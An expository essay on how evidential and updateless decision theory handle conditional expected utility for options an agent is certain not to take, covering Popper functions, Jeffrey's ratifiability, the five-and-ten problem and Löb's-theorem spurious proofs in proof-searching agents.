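# Conditional expected utility of policies an agent is certain not to adopt

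## Why the rejected policies have no defined expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each option by the utility an agent expects on condition that it takes that option. The usual definition of this conditional expectation divides by the probability that the agent takes the option. If the agent is certain it will not take the option, that probability is zero and the expected utility is undefined. Yet the agent needs that expected utility to compare the option with the others and reject it.

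Philosophers of probability have long discussed division by a zero probability. It became a practical concern for designers of idealised artificial agents, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because a program can hold a copy of its own source code and work out what it will do. Several of these researchers favour agents that choose a complete plan of behaviour before they observe anything, and certainty about their own choice is especially hard for such agents to avoid.

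### Expected utility and the meaning of "if"

An action is something the agent can do, an observation is something it can learn before it acts, and utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* concerns a student who may or may not study for an exam:

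EU(study) = Pr(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + Pr(fail if study) × U(study and fail)

Decision theories differ mainly in how they interpret "if". Evidential decision theory (EDT), which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces to Richard Jeffrey, interprets it as ordinary conditional probability. The probability of passing if you study is then Pr(pass and study) divided by Pr(study). Causal decision theory, the main rival, counts only what the action would cause.

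The two theories give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because nearly everyone who does so finds $1 million in it.

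Conditioning on an action can also cost an agent money. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only in two cases: either there is no scandal and the agent would pay on receiving the message, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains these conditions. If an agent that has read it pays, there is no scandal and the agent loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that follows EDT therefore pays. Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, and because the agent would pay, the researcher can collect the money in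 the 99.6% of cases where there is none.

The agent would have done better to decide how to respond before any message came. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Updateless policy selection means choosing a policy by its expected utility under the beliefs the agent held before observing anything. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent gives up nothing by choosing this way. An ordinary agent cannot always imitate the best policy, but an agent that selects policies can always choose to respond to each observation exactly as an ordinary agent would.

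### From Dai's first theory to the policy rule

Wei Dai proposed the first updateless theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai's algorithm received an input and looked for the best output to that input alone. In 2010 Dai found a case where this goes wrong. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if they choose different letters from A and B without talking. Each copy runs the same code and weighs only its own output, so nothing in that reasoning leads them to different letters, and they may well both choose A.

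Dai's correction was to compare complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Both copies settle on the same mapping, say "A for copy 1, B for copy 2", and each then looks up its own entry. This is the origin of the policy form of the rule. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out both versions as formulas, and the corrected version reads:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a possible history of the world, and the sum runs over all such histories. M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm were to implement f. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and left its workings open. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, fills the gap with a conditional probability, on the condition that the algorithm always follows the policy in question. The rule then becomes the evidential one, applied to policies:

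choose the policy p that maximises E[U | I adopt p]

The zero-probability problem enters at this step. Dai's own formula contains no division, but it also gives no method for finding M.

### Four policies, three of them worth 0/0

The trading agent either receives a message or doesn't, and it can either pay $100 million or keep the money, so it has four possible policies. If utility equals money, and the chance of a scandal is 0.4% whichever policy the agent adopts, the policies have the following values.

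| If a message comes | If no message comes | Expected utility ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | −0.6 |
| pay | keep | −100.2 |
| keep | pay | −100.2 |
| pay | pay | −100.6 |

An agent that always keeps its money loses $150 million in the 0.4% of cases with a scandal, an average loss of $0.6 million. An agent that pays when asked has the same average loss from the scandal and also pays $100 million in the other 99.6% of cases. The updateless agent should therefore keep its money.

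To get these numbers from the evidential rule, the agent applies the definition of a conditional expectation, a sum over the possible amounts u:

E[U | p] = Σ u × Pr(U = u and p) / Pr(p)

Let p be the policy of paying only when asked. Suppose the agent does not yet know what it will choose and gives each of the four policies a probability of 0.25. The probability that it adopts p and loses $100 million is 0.25 × 0.996, or 0.249. Dividing by 0.25 gives the probability of losing $100 million given p, which is 0.996. In the same way, the probability of losing $150 million given p is 0.001 / 0.25, or 0.004. The expected utility of p is therefore −99.6 − 0.6 = −100.2, as in the table. The 0.25 cancels out, so the answer would be the same if p had a probability of one in a million.

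Now suppose the agent is certain that it will always keep its money, so Pr(p) = 0. The probability that it adopts p and also loses $100 million cannot be larger than Pr(p), so it is also zero, and the ratio is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the same derivation for single actions. The other two rejected policies also have undefined expected utilities, and only the policy the agent will adopt still has a defined one.

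A conditional probability x has to satisfy x × Pr(p) = Pr(U = u and p). When both probabilities are zero, the equation becomes x × 0 = 0, which every x satisfies, so 0/0 has no definite value. The agent's beliefs are therefore equally compatible with −100.2 and with any other figure for the value of paying. The table still looks right to a reader because the reader works out what the researcher would do in response to each policy, but dividing the agent's probabilities no longer recovers that knowledge.

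### How an agent comes to be certain of its own choice

People are seldom certain what they will do, but standard probability theory requires an agent that knows its own code to be certain. If A implies B, a coherent probability distribution must make B at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. An agent whose beliefs are coherent in this sense is logically omniscient, which means it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths that would take centuries to calculate.

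The output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, like a digit of π. Researchers usually express such facts in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. A sentence is provable in PA if it follows from the axioms in finitely many permitted steps. Programs and their runs can be coded as numbers, so PA has sentences about what a program outputs. If the program halts, a record of its run amounts to a proof of the right answer. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code therefore assigns probability 1 to the policy it will adopt and 0 to every other.

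This problem is harder to avoid when an agent chooses policies. An agent that chooses single actions may be unsure what it will do because it is unsure what it will see. The trading agent, for example, does not know whether a message will come, but a policy already specifies what to do in either case. McAllister notes that in Dai's corrected version, the search for the best mapping does not depend on any input. So even an agent that knows little about the outside world can be certain which policy the search will return, if it knows the beliefs and code that go into the search.

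No real reasoner is logically omniscient, and Benson-Tilsen hopes that a theory of reasoning without omniscience might let an agent think coherently about a program doing something it will not do. In the best-developed theory of this kind, Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. As trading goes on, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems one after another. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, which means that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

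Such a reasoner may start out quite ignorant, but it does not stay that way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every theorem tends to 1. They also prove that if a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Suppose the trading agent faces a fresh version of its problem every day and always keeps its money. The sentences "on day n the agent does not adopt a policy of paying" are easy to write down, and a run of the agent's code proves each of them. A logical inductor therefore learns the pattern and comes to expect each refusal on the day itself, possibly long before anyone could finish the calculation. The probability of paying shrinks towards zero, and the value conditional on paying becomes a ratio of two tiny prices that no actual payment ever tests.

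A natural reply is that the agent is still uncertain while it compares its options, because it learns the result only afterwards. This may be good enough for a single unfamiliar choice, but it is a weak defence for an agent that has made many similar choices or can take a short cut. Benson-Tilsen observes that an agent with enough information about its own beliefs may deduce facts about the expected utilities of some actions, and from these deduce that it will not take them.

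### A missing value and an invented one

When a policy's expected utility is undefined, the rule cannot rank the policy, and a program that follows the definition exactly stops with an error. The error at least makes the gap in the theory visible. A working program more often has some convention for division by zero, so it returns a made-up number, and the agent acts on a comparison that treats this number as an expected utility.

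When a condition has probability zero, *Logical Induction* sets the conditional probability of every sentence to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this convention nonstandard but convenient for their proofs, and invite readers to ignore such cases. That is reasonable in a theory of belief, but an evidential agent has to consult these cases. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1. The paper's expectation of a quantity on that scale is the average of the probabilities that it exceeds 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to (k − 1)/k, for some whole number k. If each of those probabilities is 1, the average is also 1, so every policy the agent is sure to reject gets the highest possible expected utility. If a programmer chose to return 0 instead, every rejected policy would get the lowest, which can lock an agent into a poor choice. Neither value depends on what the policy would lead to.

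Agents that search for proofs can go wrong in the same way without dividing anything. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a PA proof that "if the agent adopts this policy, that outcome follows", and recommends the first policy for which it finds one. They apply it to a program that always outputs Low, in an environment where High yields 3, Med yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program does not output Med. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false first half is true regardless of its second half, so PA also proves "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3". The procedure may then name Med as the best policy, with an outcome of 3, although Med yields only 2.

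An "if" sentence like this one, which holds only because the agent will not adopt the policy, is a spurious conditional. The proof contains no mistake, and PA is generally taken to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. The sentence about Med is true, but it is a mistake to treat it as information about what Med would lead to.

Matters become more tangled when an agent looks for proofs about its own behaviour, because the proofs it finds affect what it does. The main tool for such cases is Löb's theorem. For any sentence P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. With □P for "PA proves P", Demski and Garrabrant write it as

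□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because the implication amounts only to PA being reliable about P, and one would expect PA to prove that for any sentence. It follows that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own soundness. For a proof-searching agent, P may be a sentence about the agent's own choice. If PA can show that a proof of P would lead the agent to make P true, then a proof of P exists.

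Soares and Fallenstein conclude that conditioning needs to be replaced by an account of what would follow if a deterministic program gave an output that it does not give. They doubt whether a satisfactory account exists, since it would have to say which laws of logic fail in the imagined case and what happens to other programs that depend on those laws. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory, which is closely related to Dai's theory and relies on suppositions of this kind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute probabilities under these suppositions, and notes that they identify this as the main open question for their theory.

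## A donut or a year of torture: replies from the philosophy of probability

The zero-probability problem arises even without source code. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, raises it for any perfectly rational agent, who has no chance of taking the worse of two options. One reply is that nobody is perfectly rational, so there is always some chance of choosing the worse option by mistake, and its expected utility stays defined.

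Against this, Pruss imagines a choice between a donut and a year of torture. Even a very imperfect person may have zero probability of choosing the torture. Choosing it then has no defined expected utility, which makes it hard to say why choosing the donut is rational. Pruss is unsure how strong this objection is. A defender could reply that the probability is tiny but not zero, since people do misspeak and press wrong buttons.

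### Good's theorem

Pruss's other objection concerns a theorem named after the statistician I. J. Good. According to the theorem, free information never lowers the expected value of a perfectly rational choice. Suppose an agent can have either $4 or a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin has landed heads and nothing if it has landed tails. Without more information the ticket is worth $5 on average, so the agent takes the ticket. If the agent can look at the coin first, it takes the ticket after heads and the $4 after tails, and averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = $7. In general, for options a and possible findings e:

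Σ Pr(e) × max E[U | a, e] ≥ max E[U | a]

Each maximum runs over the options. The left side cannot be smaller than the right, because an informed agent could ignore the finding and take the option it would have taken anyway. The theorem needs some independence conditions. In this example, how the coin landed must not depend on which option the agent takes.

The theorem fails for agents that make mistakes. An agent that looks and then mistakenly takes the $4 after heads and the ticket after tails averages only $2, and would have done better not to look. So, as a claim about rationality, the theorem concerns agents that are sure to maximise expected utility. But once such an agent has seen heads, it has probability zero of taking the $4, so E[U | take the $4, heads] is undefined and the maximum on the left side is taken over only one number.

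Pruss accepts that the theorem is still true as mathematics, but we lack an account of the perfectly rational agent to which people usually apply it. Pruss thinks one could probably restate the theorem for agents whose chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, but would prefer not to need this device, which some designers of artificial agents also use.

### Agents without probabilities for their own options

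Some philosophers hold that the agent assigns no probability at all to the rejected option, rather than a probability of zero. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no probabilities for the options they are choosing between. Isaac Levi later defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Onlookers may still assign probabilities to the choice, and Levi allows that people can predict their own choices when they are not deliberating about them.

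In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek quotes two of Spohn's arguments. One is that the probabilities people assign to their own options play no role in their decisions. People take the option they like best, however probable it is, so neither their choices nor their preferences could reveal those probabilities.

The other argument is about betting. Many philosophers measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which the person would bet on it. If someone thinks $90 is a fair price for a bet that pays $200 if it rains, their probability for rain is 90/200, or 0.45. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, gives an example in which this method fails for a person's own actions. Suppose someone would switch to a less attractive option only for a gain of more than $4. They should accept a bet on that option that costs $10 and pays $15, because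 they can then take the option and gain $5. They should refuse a bet that costs $4 and pays $6, because it would gain them only $2. Both bets cost two thirds of their payout, yet the person should accept one and refuse the other, so there is no betting rate that gives their probability.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that principles of rational choice would become trivial if options had probabilities. Applied to Pruss's case, the argument starts with someone offering the chooser a bet that pays $1 if the chooser takes the donut. The chooser can accept the bet and then take the donut, so any price up to $1 is acceptable. If probabilities are betting rates, the chooser's probability for taking the donut is 1. Levi also holds that an option is unavailable to a person who is certain not to take it. Only the donut is then available, so a principle of rational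 choice has no options left to rule out. The same would happen in every choice where one option is better, which Levi calls "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". Levi therefore forbids assigning options any probabilities that could be used to calculate expected utility.

Rabinowicz replies that a person may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but will not accelerate if there is some doubt that they will swerve. Similarly, someone with the slightest doubt that they will take the donut should not pay $1 for a bet that pays back at most $1. Levi answers that the bet and the donut make up a single option for a deliberating agent, who must take for granted that they will carry out whatever they choose.

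Rabinowicz concedes that people have no betting rates for their current options, but concludes that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek agrees, and gives the example of a bet that pays a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally almost certain to fall asleep, but with so much money at stake he might lie awake until morning, so the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure.

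Hájek also argues that people plainly do have probabilities for their options. Someone choosing a drink with dinner can judge that they are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. On Spohn and Levi's view, a probability that someone held in the afternoon would vanish when they began to deliberate, without any new evidence, and return when they had decided.

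Joyce (2007) maintains in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. He holds that their beliefs about what they are about to do are so close to the causes of the action that they create their own evidence. Hájek takes this to mean that agents have better evidence about their choices than onlookers do. Rabinowicz adds that agents' probabilities for their own actions can be useful, since a person can save time by thinking less about options they are unlikely to take.

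Levi's ban also spreads to other events. If an event is more likely given one option than given another, an agent can work backwards from the probability of the event to the probability of the option. The trading agent from the scandal example receives a message with probability 0.996 if its policy is to pay when asked, and with probability 0.004 if its policy is to refuse. From its probability of receiving a message, it can therefore calculate the probability that it adopts a policy of paying when asked:

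Pr(pay when asked) = (Pr(message) − 0.004) / (0.996 − 0.004)

To obey the ban, the agent could have no opinion about whether a message will come. Levi accepts a similar consequence for Newcomb's problem and concludes that it is not a proper decision problem. This is a serious drawback for a theory of agents that others can predict, since such cases were the reason for choosing policies.

Hájek replies to the argument about availability that people can be certain they will choose rationally without being certain which option is rational, and that they deliberate to find out. Levi could say that an ideally rational agent sees the answer at once, but Hájek points out that such an agent has no need to deliberate. A logically omniscient program has no need to either, so there is no period of deliberation during which its probabilities could lapse, and it remains certain of its choice.

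Even for people, the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own options would not supply the missing expected utility. If the torture has no probability, the ratio that defines its conditional expected utility has no denominator, so it is undefined, just as it is when the denominator is zero. Rabinowicz notes that evidential decision theory could survive the ban if agents had probabilities for the consequences of each option without having probabilities for the options. Spohn suggested this in 1978, and Levi accepts theories of this kind. The conditional probabilities must then come from somewhere other than the ratio.

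### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, proposes to take conditional probability as basic and define ordinary probability as a special case of it. In one of Hájek's examples, someone has seen a die land on an odd number, so the probability that it landed on an even number is now zero. The probability that it landed even, given that it landed even, should surely still be 1, but the ratio formula gives no answer because it divides by zero.

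Karl Popper, Alfréd Rényi and others worked out axioms for conditional probabilities that do not rest on ratios. Philosophers call the functions that satisfy Popper's version Popper functions. The systems differ in detail, but for conditions that could be true the main rules are:

1. Under any one condition C, probabilities behave in the ordinary way. None is negative, a necessary truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up.
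2. Pr(C | C) = 1.
3. Pr(A and B | C) = Pr(A | B and C) × Pr(B | C).

The ordinary probability of A is its probability given a necessary truth. If C in the third rule is a necessary truth, the rule becomes Pr(A and B) = Pr(A | B) × Pr(B). When Pr(B) is above zero, dividing both sides by it gives the familiar ratio, Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B). When Pr(B) is zero, the ratio is undefined, but Pr(A | B) can still have a value.

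In the donut case, let T be the proposition that the chooser asks for the torture, and S the proposition that a year of agony follows. Suppose the donut has a utility of 1 and the agony a utility of −1,000. The chooser is certain to ask for the donut, so Pr(T) = 0, but can still hold that Pr(S | T) = 1, because the third rule then requires only that 0 = 1 × 0. Asking for the torture therefore has a defined expected utility of −1,000, and the chooser can reject it because the donut's is 1. The same approach supplies the missing expected utility in the coin example, where an agent that has seen heads can assign an expected utility of 4 to taking the $4 even though it is certain to take the ticket.

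### Coherent values that are wrong

Another chooser might believe that anyone who asks for the torture will be spared and given a prize with a utility of 1,000. If R is the proposition that this happens, the chooser holds that Pr(R | T) = 1. The third rule allows this, since it again requires only that 0 = 1 × 0, and asking for the torture now has an expected utility of 1,000. The second rule allows it too, because it covers only what follows logically from asking for torture, and it doesn't follow logically that the torturer will oblige.

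The rules do connect the values of different rejected options. If there are only two ways to ask for the torture, politely and rudely, the expected utility of asking must lie between those of asking politely and asking rudely. But this holds whether both are worth 1,000 or both are worth −1,000. An agent's answers can therefore satisfy the rules of coherence and still all be wrong.

An agent that sets a value too high will usually discover the error. If it rates the torture at 1,000 and maximises expected utility, it will ask for the torture, so it was wrong to be certain that it would not. But it may never discover that a value is too low. Suppose someone is certain to ask for the torture and believes that asking for the donut would bring something twice as bad, with a utility of −2,000. This person satisfies all three rules, maximises expected utility and predicts their own choice correctly,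 but doesn't find out that they were wrong about the donut because they never ask for it.

Hájek could reply that such beliefs are coherent but absurd, and that in ordinary cases the right conditional probability is obvious. His example is a point chosen at random on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2, even though the equator has no area and the point therefore has probability zero of lying on it.

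Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, shows that such answers rest on unstated assumptions. Suppose instead that the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. What is the probability that it is closer to the equator than to a pole? Half the length of the circle is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But about 71% of the Earth's surface is closer to the equator, and every point on the surface lies on some circle through the poles, so if all these circles are alike, 0.71 seems right too. The original probabilities are compatible with both answers. To get 1/2, one must also require that the conditional probabilities stay the same when the sphere rotates. Myrvold concludes that anyone who uses such probabilities should specify the values explicitly and not rely on intuition.

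The choice between a donut and torture has no such symmetry. A sensible chooser rates the torture at −1,000 because they know about pain and what torturers do, but when Pr(T) is zero, the axioms permit them to keep using that knowledge without requiring it. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, has said that primitive conditional probabilities help somewhat, but give good answers only to an agent that already knows enough about the structure of its situation. They may be enough for an agent whose designers gave it a correct model of its environment. An agent that has to learn what its options lead to still needs some way to learn about the ones it never takes.

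The three rules apply only to conditions that could be true, which creates a further difficulty for logically omniscient programs. If a program's code settles that it will refuse to pay, then "this program pays" contradicts a theorem, so a logically omniscient agent treats it as a contradiction. The second rule gives it probability 1 given itself, but the first gives a contradiction probability 0 under any condition. Popper's system avoids this conflict by giving every proposition probability 1 on an impossible condition. *Logical Induction* uses the same convention, which is useless for comparing policies. Primitive conditional probabilities therefore help an agent that regards the rejected option as possible, but not one that can refute it by logic alone.

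### Jeffrey's slips between decision and act

Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential decision theory its standard form, faced a related difficulty. Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the option with the highest conditional expected utility is not always the best one. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he therefore added the requirement that an agent choose the act that is best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted in Halpern 2018, *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*). Jeffrey called such an act ratifiable.

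To apply the test, an agent supposes that it has decided on act A and asks whether it would then do better to perform another act, B. This requires the expected utility of performing B given a decision to perform A. If agents always do what they decide to do, deciding on A and performing B has probability zero. Jeffrey therefore limited the test to agents that think they might slip, that is, decide on one act and find themselves performing another.

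Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem always foresees the agent's decision but not its slips. The agent then receives the following amounts.

| Decision | Performs: take only the closed box | Performs: take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| take both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent that has decided to take only the closed box would do better to slip and take both, while one that has decided to take both would lose $1,000 by slipping. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable decision, so with this test Jeffrey's theory leads to the same choice as causal decision theory.

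Levi would reject this setup of the test, because he holds that something counts as an option only if the agent is certain to carry it out after choosing it. The slips also solve only part of the problem. They give a positive probability to performing an act the agent has decided against, but each row of the table also requires the decision itself to have a positive probability.

Skyrms (1990) proves in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that if an agent knows in advance that it will maximise expected utility, as causal decision theory calculates it, and knows how it will break ties, then it is certain from the start that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent therefore gives zero probability to deciding on the closed box alone, so the first row of the table has no defined values.

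Halpern assumes that every act has a positive probability. In a footnote, he says it would be more reasonable to start with a separate set of conditional probabilities for each act, which amounts to taking conditional probability as basic.

Once an agent has made up its mind, the evidential values of the acts it rejected are undefined, so Skyrms uses the values that they approach as deliberation ends. In one of his examples, a kindly demon predicts which of two acts an agent will choose and prepares a reward for that act. The reward is worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and the agent gets nothing if it performs the other act instead. The agent is certain that the demon will be right, so the first act has a conditional expected utility of 1 throughout deliberation, and the second has 2.

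Now suppose the agent settles on the first act. The limiting value of the second act is still 2. But the demon has prepared for the first act, so an agent that slipped at the last moment and performed the second would get nothing. Zero is therefore the value of performing the second act after deciding on the first, while 2 is the value of being an agent that decides on the second. An agent that selects policies needs the value of 2, but it would calculate zero if it valued the second act by considering slips in carrying out the first decision.

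## The five-and-ten problem: how an agent settles on the worse option

Suppose an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it can assign almost any value to taking the $10, and a low enough value will make it take the $5. Researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. The choice is deliberately easy and the agent knows everything about the bills, so any mistake must come from how it reasons about itself.

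### A belief that no experience corrects

Let utility be the number of dollars the agent receives, so E[U | take $5] = 5. The agent is certain to take the $5, so Pr(take $10) = 0. Let c be the value it uses for E[U | take $10]. Because taking the $10 has probability zero, the agent's other beliefs place no limit on c.

If c is below 5, the agent takes the $5, as it predicted, so it never discovers that c is too low, just as in the choice between the donut and the torture. If c is above 5, it takes the $10, so it was wrong to be certain of taking the $5. An agent that maximises expected utility and is rightly certain of taking the $5 therefore cannot have the true value, c = 10, but it can have c = 0, c = 4.99 or c = −1,000, however often it repeats the choice.

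An agent's certainty that it will take the $10 is just as stable, whatever value below 10 it assigns to taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people are usually in this position. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm because they take the $10 anyway. But an agent that takes the $5 because it believes something equally absurd about the $10 gets $5 less than it could have every time.

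An agent can conclude that the worse option is better because it knows that it chooses well. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that supposes it will choose $5 over $10. The agent knows that it always chooses the most money, so it infers that $5 must be more than $10 in this case and therefore chooses the $5.

The same thing can happen with whole policies. Let m be the utility of the worst outcome the agent can imagine, and let p be any policy whose true expected utility is above m. Suppose the agent is certain to adopt p and expects m from every other policy q:

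E[U | p] > m = E[U | q]

The agent then adopts p, and nothing it observes contradicts its beliefs. In the scandal example, the worst policy was to pay $100 million whether or not a message came, which had an expected utility of −100.6 (in millions of dollars). The worst imaginable outcome, paying and still suffering the scandal, has a utility of −250. An agent that is certain it will always pay, and expects −250 from any other policy, will keep paying, even though never paying would lose it only $0.6 million on average.

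Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a similar result about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a very general learning agent. AIXI starts with a prior that gives some probability to every computable environment, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, where rewards range from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary computable policy and add one environment to an ordinary prior. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives zero reward forever.

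Leike and Hutter can give the added environment about 99% of the total probability. While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so no observation changes their relative weights. Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01, because the added environment then gives no reward, and the ordinary prior has only 1% of the weight and a maximum value of 1. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, however poor the policy is. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic.

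AIXI never divides by zero, because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, which gives every action a defined value. It gets locked in only because it lacks experience with the actions it avoids. Leike and Hutter's result requires an unlucky or malicious prior, whereas an agent in the five-and-ten problem can be right about everything to which it assigns positive probability and still be stuck.

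### A proof that makes itself true

This leaves open why an agent would undervalue the $10. Logic alone can cause this in an agent that bases its decisions on proofs. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice the danger, in Vladimir Slepnev's designs, which apply updateless decision theory by searching for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant give a simple agent, A, and a universe, U, which amount to the following:

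```
A():
    for a long time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                               return 10

U():
    if A() = 10:  return 10
    if A() = 5:   return 5
```

The agent and universe programs can refer to each other's code through quining, a standard technique for writing programs that contain their own description. The universe pays out the value of the bill the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 is better and takes the $10 if it finds none. One would expect it to find none, since $5 is less than $10.

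In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. The argument concerns this sentence, S:

S = "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0"

It uses Löb's theorem, with □S again short for "PA proves S".

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. S has x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent's search finds a proof with x > y, and the agent returns 5.
3. The universe returns 5 when the agent does, so the first half of S is true.
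4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of S is true simply because its condition is false.
5. Both halves are true, so S is true. Hence, if PA proves S, then S is true: □S → S.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, and PA can carry out this reasoning itself. So PA proves □S → S.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
8. The agent finds the proof and returns 5.

Löb proved the theorem to answer a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as an article in Inference recounts. Henkin had asked whether a sentence is provable if it is constructed to be true exactly when it is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is. S is in much the same position, because the agent's code ensures that a proof of S would make S true.

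Line 2 has a gap because a proof of S might exist but be too long for the agent to find, in which case □S would not guarantee that the agent returns 5. Benson-Tilsen closes the gap by giving the agent an oracle that correctly answers whether PA proves any given sentence. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so the phenomenon does not depend on unlimited computing power.

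The same argument does not lead the agent to the $10. A proof of "if A() = 5 then U() = 0, and if A() = 10 then U() = 10" would not by itself make the agent return 10, because the agent returns 10 only if it finds no proof with x > y. PA would also have to prove that a proof of this sentence and a proof with x > y cannot both exist. As Eigil Rischel explains in the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the argument, this would require assuming PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent.

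Demski adds that reversing the two checks in the code would lead the agent to take the $10. In a more symmetric program, which acts on whichever comparison it proves first, the outcome can depend on the order of the search. Benson-Tilsen identifies what such an agent must know about itself for the argument to work. For example, it must know that if there is a proof that the $10 leads to 0, its search will reach that proof before any proof that the $10 leads to something else. People who build theorem provers seldom consider that the search order could affect which theorems are true, so Demski thinks a designer could easily, by accident, pick an order that favours the $5.

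### Why a valid proof leads to a bad choice

Every step of the argument is valid, and S is true. PA also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", which follows directly from the universe's code. This is consistent with "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" because the agent does not take 10. Only the first conditional describes what the universe does with its input. The second is a spurious conditional, but the agent's code gives it no way to tell the two apart.

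Unlike the program in the earlier example of a spurious conditional, which outputs Low whatever anyone proves about it, this agent takes the $5 partly because of the proof it finds. If it had found no proof that the $5 was better, it would have taken the $10 and received $10, and S would have been false.

One commenter, Ian Televan, objects that the program was never written to maximise utility. It was written to return 5 if it finds a certain kind of proof, and it does that. Demski accepts this description but replies that the design is still bad because it picks 5 when 10 is better. The code looks reasonable to anyone who has not heard of spurious proofs, and according to Demski, someone once seriously proposed something like it.

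Checking proofs more carefully does not help. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate search program and, if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. The agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The search program looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other choice yields at most 5. If it found one, the agent would take action 1 and so make the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the agent takes action 1 after correctly verifying every line. Vladimir Nesov comments that this search program differs from an ordinary one only in ignoring the natural proofs, and that if an agent trusts such a program, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

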